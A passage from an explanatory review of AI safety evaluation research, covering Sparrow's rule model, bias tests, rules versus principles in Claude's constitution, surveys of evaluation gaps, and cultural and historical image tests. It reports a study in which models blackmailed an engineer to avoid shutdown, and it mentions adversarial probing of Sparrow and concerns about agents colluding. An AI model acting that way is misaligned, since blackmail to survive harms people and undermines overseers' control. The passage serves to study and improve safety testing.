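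| Draft | Preference factor | Rule factor, 3 rules | Score, 3 rules | Rule factor, 23 rules | Score, 23 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a share | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.86 | **0.63** |
| Explains the options | 0.62 | 0.95 | **0.59** | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The cautious draft wins easily with three rules but loses with 23, although the violation is the same. The 20 extra rules, which neither draft breaks, reduce the weight of the broken one. If the rule model predicted the violation with near certainty (q = 0.001), the first draft would score 0.52 and lose again. The weakness therefore matters most when the rule model's prediction is less certain, or when raters strongly prefer the offending reply.

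Using the lowest rule score instead of the mean would prevent this. Glaese and colleagues do the equivalent when they test whether a conversation broke any rule, by taking the highest probability of a violation across the rules. During training they average the scores, which also spreads one violation over 23 rules, but they rescale the scores first, and this may offset some of the dilution.

### What the rules achieved

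When raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. This figure covers the 18 specific prohibitions and depends on the raters' effort and skill. The raters were paid workers from a crowdsourcing platform, and a determined attacker might have succeeded more often.

When Sparrow answered a factual question with evidence, raters found the answer both plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time, compared with 61% for a version that relied on a prompt and always searched. On the test questions for GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system, Sparrow's figure was only 54%. An answer can be well supported by a web page and still be false if the page is wrong, so some of the authors checked the facts in 100 ordinary conversations themselves. They judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true.

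The group also tested whether specific rules work better than a general one. They collected 1,078 conversations in which raters probed either for a specific violation or for harm in general, and had other raters judge all of them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between raters was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it was harmful. This is good evidence that people judge specific rules more consistently, though even 0.53 leaves plenty of disagreement.

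Specific rules also seemed to help the classifier. The rule model reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for a classifier that only labelled conversations safe or unsafe. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen bad conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. The specific rules may not account for the whole difference, because the rule model answered a written question about each rule, while the other classifier had a new output layer trained from scratch.

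The general rule had the advantage of revealing harms that no specific rule covered. These appeared in at least 19 of 566 conversations that probed the rule, and all were either misinformation or information hazards, such as leaks of private data. The group had not drawn any rules from that area of the 2021 taxonomy.

Sparrow did not improve on the original agent for five rules: those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that Sparrow often found web pages to support an answer it shouldn't have given, and that they had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters. The second explanation does not fit medical advice very well, because the group had 1,168 ratings for that rule and only 284 for sexual aggression, which is not among the five. Search is the more likely cause there, since the web has plenty of medical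 advice and raters may well prefer an answer that cites some.

In the 2021 study, 62.3% of raters reported that labelling toxic text affected their well-being more than other labelling did. For Sparrow, the group capped the amount of work on sensitive rules and let people skip tasks without penalty. After probing, raters reported a worse effect than from similar tasks without harmful language in only 2.3% of surveys. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but the precautions may have helped, though they also limited the data and so weakened training on some of the most hurtful language.

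### Bias that no single answer reveals

All the rules address instance harms, which a rater can recognise in a single conversation. For example, a rater could mark a sentence as a stereotype if Sparrow wrote that women make poor scientists. But if Sparrow left women out whenever someone asked about notable scientists, no single answer would break a rule, because this is a distributional harm that is visible only across many answers.

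Hendricks and her co-authors looked for such harms with sentences like "The mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car", and asked whom "she" refers to. A model that picks the customer is following a stereotype. Their bias score is

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that take a side) − 1

so 0 means an even balance and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. On Winogender, a set of such sentences, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10. The gap in accuracy between questions whose right answer fits the stereotype and those whose right answer contradicts it thus grew from 6 to 10 percentage points.

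BBQ, another test set, includes ambiguous questions to which the right answer is "I don't know". For these, the group multiplied s by the share of questions on which the model took a side, and the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10. The score can double like this without any change in s. For example, a hypothetical model takes a side on 20 of 200 ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in 15 of those, so s is 0.5 and the score is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. After training, it takes a side on 40 questions and follows the stereotype in 30, so s is still 0.5 but the score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

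Glaese and colleagues found that much of the real increase arose this way, because the trained model was less likely to answer that it didn't know. Raters who reward helpful answers may have taught it to guess. The increase was small, but it occurred in 10 of the 11 categories of people that BBQ covers. This result and the detoxification study suggest that developers should measure distributional harms separately, since reducing the harms that raters can see may make distributional harms worse.

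### Who should write the rules

Sparrow's rules came from researchers and the experts they consulted. All the raters who interpreted the rules lived in the United Kingdom, had English as their first language and held a degree, and 81% of them were white. Their backgrounds matter for rules such as the one against microaggressions (subtle slights against marginalised groups), on which agreement between raters was poor. Glaese and colleagues wanted users and affected groups to have more say in future. They also warned that their method would enforce harmful rules just as well as good ones.

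Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, tried a broader approach by asking about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the company condensed into 75 principles. Most statements had wide support, although the participants fell into two groups of opinion. A vote gives the rules more legitimacy than a meeting of researchers does, but minorities can still be outvoted, even on what counts as a slur against them. Someone also still has to decide whether a given reply breaks a rule.

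### Rules or reasons

Anthropic had already used Sparrow's rules as one source for the first published constitution of Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity*, other sources included the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The company turned these sources into instructions to choose the least objectionable of several responses, and a model applied them in place of human raters. Anthropic reported better results with general principles than with narrow ones. This need not contradict the Sparrow experiment, which measured how well people agree, because a single model may apply a vague principle fairly consistently.

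In January 2026 Anthropic moved further from lists of rules. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company now wanted models to understand why it asked them to behave in certain ways. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules, which are more transparent in advance, with good judgement, which a model can adapt to the situation. It favours judgement in most cases but keeps firm rules for some of the most dangerous ones. Lawyers call this the choice between rules, such as a speed limit, and standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* covers the choice in those terms.

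Teaching a model the reason for a rule could help it recognize sensible exceptions. A model that has learned only Sparrow's rule against giving medical advice might refuse to tell someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. If it has also learned that the rule exists because a chatbot cannot examine a patient, it has grounds to treat this case differently. But the same reasoning can also lead it to make bad exceptions, and a rater will find it harder to tell these from sensible ones.

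Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether it helps to teach older Claude models the reasons for good behaviour. They put the models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, gives the main figures. Training on examples of good behaviour cut the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the same examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. Training the model to advise users on their own dilemmas worked as well as training on scenarios like the test, and took 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

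Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results on separate audits. That is a reason to be cautious about Sparrow's 8%, because Sparrow's developers measured it with the same rules and the same kind of probing they had used in training. But the 2026 comparison was between examples with and without reasons and did not include a rule model like Sparrow's, so it does not show that explained principles work better than rules backed by a reward. Kutasov and colleagues also measured success by counting acts of blackmail, a specific violation of the kind Sparrow's raters looked for.

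## Surveys of safety testing and new test sets

The slight rise in Sparrow's stereotyping showed up only in a separate test. The designer of such a test first has to decide what it should measure. In *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, Rauh and colleagues drew on other researchers' criticisms of existing tests and on their own work with Gopher to name six characteristics of a harm that a designer should specify. The table applies these characteristics to "He was a doctor", a sentence that is harmless by itself.

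| Characteristic | What the designer decides | "He was a doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the harm | Which effect on people the score stands for | People come to think of medicine as a man's job |
| Representation, allocation or capability | Whether the harm lies in how text portrays a group, in who gets a job or loan, or in how well the model works for each group | Portrayal, though a hiring tool with the same habit could cost women jobs |
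| Instance or distributional | Whether one output does harm or only many together | Many, if the model nearly always makes doctors male |
| Context | Which surrounding text, application and culture the test assumes | Fine if the user had mentioned a Dr John Smith, wrong in a translation from a language whose pronouns have no gender |
| Recipient | Whether the harm falls on the people described, the reader, the apparent author or society | Women doctors, whom the model leaves out, and girls who read its stories |
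| Demographic groups | Which groups to compare and how to find them in text | Pronouns show the gender of the person described but not the reader's |

Hendricks and her co-authors then sorted 17 existing tests by these characteristics. Only four dealt with instance harms, and all but three covered harm to the people a text describes. Most used short passages, all were in English, and none measured who gets a job or a loan. A developer who ran all 17 would have learned much about how a model writes about women or Muslims, but little about how it affects its users.

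### A comment classifier put to another use

Many of these tests rely on Perspective API, the toxicity classifier used in the 2021 detoxification study. It was trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, and its developers intended it mainly to help human moderators. Its documentation lists fully automated moderation as a use to avoid.

Rauh and colleagues used their characteristics to examine what happens when researchers apply the comment classifier to language models' output. One problem is that the classifier scores a comment without the thread around it. If a programmer writes that some experiments have a bug and that "they should all be killed", the last words sound like a threat only out of context. A long passage from a model may also differ from the comments the classifier was trained on.

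The people harmed also differ, since Perspective's definition of toxicity concerns readers who might leave a discussion, whereas most tests of language models concern the people described. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur, but it isn't clear that readers would accept the same word from a model that only claims to belong to the group. Moderators also have to weigh a commenter's freedom of speech, which a model does not have, so a developer may reasonably draw a stricter line.

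The argument in this case study is based on how the classifier was built. Its experimental support comes from the 2021 study, whose raters often disagreed with the classifier's high scores. Rauh and colleagues recommend that designers write their own definition of toxicity for their intended setting, starting by asking who would find a text toxic.

### Misinformation at three layers

Even a well-designed test of a model's output leaves out what people do with that output. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), with Hendricks fifth of 13 authors, proposed testing at three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. They based this on an idea from safety engineering that accidents can arise from the way parts and people interact, even if each part passes its own inspection.

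Their main example is misinformation. In May 2023 an AI-generated image led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the American stock market briefly fell. A capability test could measure how realistic a model's pictures of invented events are. For text, researchers can check a model's statements against Wikipedia, count how many of them a cited source supports, or ask it questions that invite popular misconceptions. But falsehood does not reliably predict harm. A fake video of a cat scuba diving will fool hardly anyone, though a genuine photograph may fool many people if its caption is false.

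Tests of human interaction measure whether people believe what they see. Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies in which AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation. These tests can also reveal side effects of warning labels. When some false items are labelled, people may trust the unlabelled ones more. A label on the Pentagon picture could therefore have made the next unlabelled fake more convincing, and testing the image generator alone would not have shown this.

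At the systemic layer, researchers study newsrooms, markets and public trust. They can follow surveys of trust in the media, or estimate how much of what a population reads is false. Weidinger and colleagues also mention a comparison of places with different access to a generative model by their activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Some harm at this layer can occur even if no fake fools anyone, because once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone accused of a crime can dismiss a genuine video as synthetic.

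### Counting the tests

To see which layers researchers had covered, the group collected every evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. They included sets of inputs with a way to score the outputs, and methods such as user studies, but only if someone had published results from using them on a generative system. In a summary of the work, *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023) put 85.6% of the evaluations at the capability layer, 9.1% at human interaction and 5.3% at systemic impact.

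The group described three gaps: several kinds of harm had few tests or none, few tests took account of users or society, and three quarters of all tests covered only text. A second paper, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), repeated the survey with a more systematic search and found more than 200 evaluations. Hendricks was fourth of its 16 authors.

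| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Latest evaluations included | 10 October 2023 | 15 December 2023 |
| How the group found them | Own and reviewers' knowledge | Academic databases, developers' documents, citations and a public form |
| Tests of representation harms | 83 | 95, including toxicity |
| Share of these on links between binary gender and occupation | 17% | 23% |
| Tests of audio output | 4 | 4 |
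| Tests of video output | 0 | 0 |

The two cut-off dates are about two months apart, so the differences probably come more from the wider search than from changes in the field. The gaps remained after the wider search, which makes it less likely that they appeared only because the first survey missed relevant work.

Many tests of gender and occupation trace back to Winogender, which researchers built to study how a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers of language models, including Sparrow's, then adopted it as a test of bias, and it later inspired checks on image generators such as DALL-E 2. Reusing a test saves work and lets developers compare results. But the focus on gender and occupation, which made sense for studying pronouns, now shapes what counts as bias in images, while age, disability, religion and social class have received much less attention.

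The shares by layer are harder to interpret. The 2024 survey covered only publications in English, and neither survey could count unpublished company tests. Since companies often study users while developing a product and rarely publish the results, the true share of tests with people may well be higher than 9.1%. A simple count also gives a list of test sentences the same weight as a long study of a labour market. Even a sensible testing programme would probably contain more lists than long studies, because lists are cheaper to produce. The absence of any video tests is stronger evidence of neglect than the percentages are.

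Both papers suggest quick ways to fill the gaps. One is to have a captioning model describe a generated image and then run a text test on the caption. Hendricks's early work shows that this is risky. If the captioning model tends to call anyone on a motorcycle a man, as the models in her 2018 study did, the test will show a bias that may not be in the image. Transcribing speech has a similar drawback, because a transcript omits sarcasm and doesn't reveal whose voice the model has imitated.

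### Why the outer layers are hard to test

Hendricks and her co-authors do not think more tests would be enough to make a system safe. People can't test for harms they haven't anticipated, and a general-purpose model has more uses than anyone can list. A test may also fail to measure what it is supposed to measure. For example, one test of stereotypes counted the pairing of "Norwegian" with "salmon" as a stereotype.

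They also argue that no evaluation is neutral. A tester who measures bias by gender and occupation has decided which unfairness matters most, and still has to compare the result with some threshold for what is safe enough. They want that threshold to come from a legitimate process, such as public deliberation that includes the people affected. Including everyone in the tests is not always right, because comparing results across ethnic groups or sexual orientations requires recording traits that some people have good reason to keep private.

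The most practical objection to the framework, which the group itself describes, is that its outer layers are slow and expensive to test. Developers can run an automated test repeatedly during training and compare the scores of different models. A long study of how one hospital uses a model is more realistic, but its results may not apply to other hospitals. Small experiments can miss slight effects that matter across millions of users, and a study of social effects after release comes too late to prevent the first harms.

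Weidinger and colleagues reply that work on all three layers can begin before release, through pilot projects, forecasts or studies of similar technology already in use. They propose that model developers mainly test capabilities, companies that build applications study their users, and governments and other outside bodies examine effects on society.

This plan is reasonable, but if a developer replaces its model every few months, a year-long study will describe a model that few people still use. Findings about people should last longer. The effect of warning labels on trust, for instance, probably depends more on readers than on which model made the picture, so a developer could reuse that result and repeat only the cheaper capability tests for each new model.

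### What developers have done

Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) described Google DeepMind's own practice in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, with Hendricks seventh of 19 authors. The company ran two separate kinds of test on the Gemini models. Development evaluations gave the model's builders regular feedback. Assurance evaluations used prompts the builders had not seen, and the company ran them before deciding on a release. This separation, which Sparrow's tests lacked, guards against a team improving a score until it no longer reflects the model's safety.

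Most of the Gemini tests still belonged to the innermost layer. The teams relied mainly on fixed test sets with automatic scoring, and used classifiers to imitate human raters where the volume was too great for people. Raters also held adversarial conversations with the model, adapting to its replies, but they were looking for bad outputs, not studying how an ordinary user would react. Later, product teams tested new applications with selected testers, released them gradually and monitored feedback. Weidinger and colleagues also cite experiments at several leading laboratories on how AI affects its users. Developers had therefore begun work on the middle layer by 2024, but it was far from routine.

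More recent evidence suggests that testing has not kept up with agents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systematic evaluations of agents' reliability remain limited and lack common standards. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, so tests before release would miss them. The report also mentions a concern that agents might collude with one another, though there was little evidence of this when it was published in February.

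The Hugging Face attack in July supplied some. It also exposes a weakness in the three layers, because the middle layer covers how a model interacts with people, and these agents interacted mostly with each other. A developer could test the agents' collective behaviour as a capability, but only by running large numbers of them together.

### Century and the judgement of historians

Hendricks has also helped to build test sets for some of the gaps. *Century* (Akbulut, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) tests how models describe sensitive historical images. A description can list the visible objects correctly and still be bad. The caption for a photograph of ruins needs to explain who destroyed the town, and a wrong explanation may erase what happened to its people. One model described an image of the Syrian town of Hama after the massacre of 1982 as Hiroshima after the atomic bomb. A map of the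 Ethiopian civil war was described as a map of the Republic of Texas in 1836.

The group chose 1,500 images from a collection of 37.8 million records taken from Wikipedia. They searched it for pages about conflict, oppression, discrimination and reform, using terms from a database of linked facts and from two language models, and added some images from Wikipedia's lists of important photographs. To check the selection, they recruited 151 people through a crowdsourcing platform. All were fluent in English and reported relevant research experience, such as a degree in history. Three people rated the sensitivity of each image. For 90.9% of the images, at least one rater found the image somewhat sensitive or more, but the average rating reached that level for only 55.8%. The raters therefore disagreed about the sensitivity of many images in the set.

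The group scored the models' descriptions against standards from museums and archives, which it sorted under accuracy, thoroughness and objectivity. Several language models rated descriptions of all 1,500 images, and crowd workers rated descriptions of 63. GPT-4 Omni did best of the four models tested, and the table shows how many of its descriptions met each standard.

| Standard | Rated by models | Rated by people |
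|---|---|---|
| Identifies the subject correctly | 53.3% | 45.5% |
| Suits a beginner | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| Gives each aspect due weight | 53.1% | 40.2% |
| Does not state opinions as facts | 69.8% | 38.1% |
| Avoids loaded language | 76.5% | 36.5% |

Human raters were stricter than the automatic ratings throughout. The smaller sample of images may explain part of the difference, but it would not easily explain why the gap is 8 percentage points for identification and 40 for loaded language. The automatic ratings seem usable as a rough guide to whether a model has recognised an event, but much less reliable on the tone of its description.

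The identification scores are limited because the models saw each image without a caption, and some images contain too little to identify the event. One image, meant to represent a battle, shows a modern monastery on the site, so even a historian might fail to name the event. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are also weak evidence about current models.

A history degree helps a rater judge whether a description is accurate, but gives the rater less authority to judge whether it is objective. Akbulut and colleagues point out that a persecuted community might want a caption to condemn what happened, while museum guidelines would call for neutral wording. They advise developers to consult the communities concerned before relying on the objectivity scores.

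### Local knowledge and cultural expectations

*Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024) describes CulturalVQA, a test set that Hendricks co-wrote. It has 2,378 questions about images from 11 countries on five continents, written by people who know the cultures concerned. The questions cover food, drink and clothing, as well as customs that outsiders may not recognise, such as waltzing at a German wedding. The researchers included more African and Islamic countries than usual because earlier collections had neglected them.

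That is an average of about 216 questions per country. *CultureVLM* (2025) introduces a much larger test of 31,382 questions, but they cover 188 countries and regions, or about 167 each. The larger set is better for finding places that a model knows nothing about. Neither test has enough questions per country to represent the variety within a country such as India, where one state's wedding customs may be unfamiliar to people from another. A local annotator can establish what a dish is called or what a gesture usually means, so a model that gets this wrong has clearly made a mistake. It is harder for a few annotators to settle which customs are typical of a whole nation.

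The same problem is harder to avoid in image generators, because a picture of a wedding has to show particular clothes, food and guests, while a written answer can mention that weddings differ from place to place. *CulturalFrames* (2025), another study that Hendricks co-wrote, tested this with 3,637 images generated from 983 prompts. Raters from the relevant countries judged whether the images matched what they would expect, and on average the models missed those expectations 44% of the time.

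For this purpose the raters' opinion is what matters, so no separate fact could prove them wrong. The 44% is good evidence that image generators often disappoint people who know the culture. But it combines different kinds of failure, such as a picture that leaves out something the prompt asked for and one that shows a bride in a dress from the rater's grandmother's time. It also doesn't measure how the pictures affect people who don't know the culture and may take them as accurate. To measure that, researchers would have to show the images to such people and ask what they believe afterwards.
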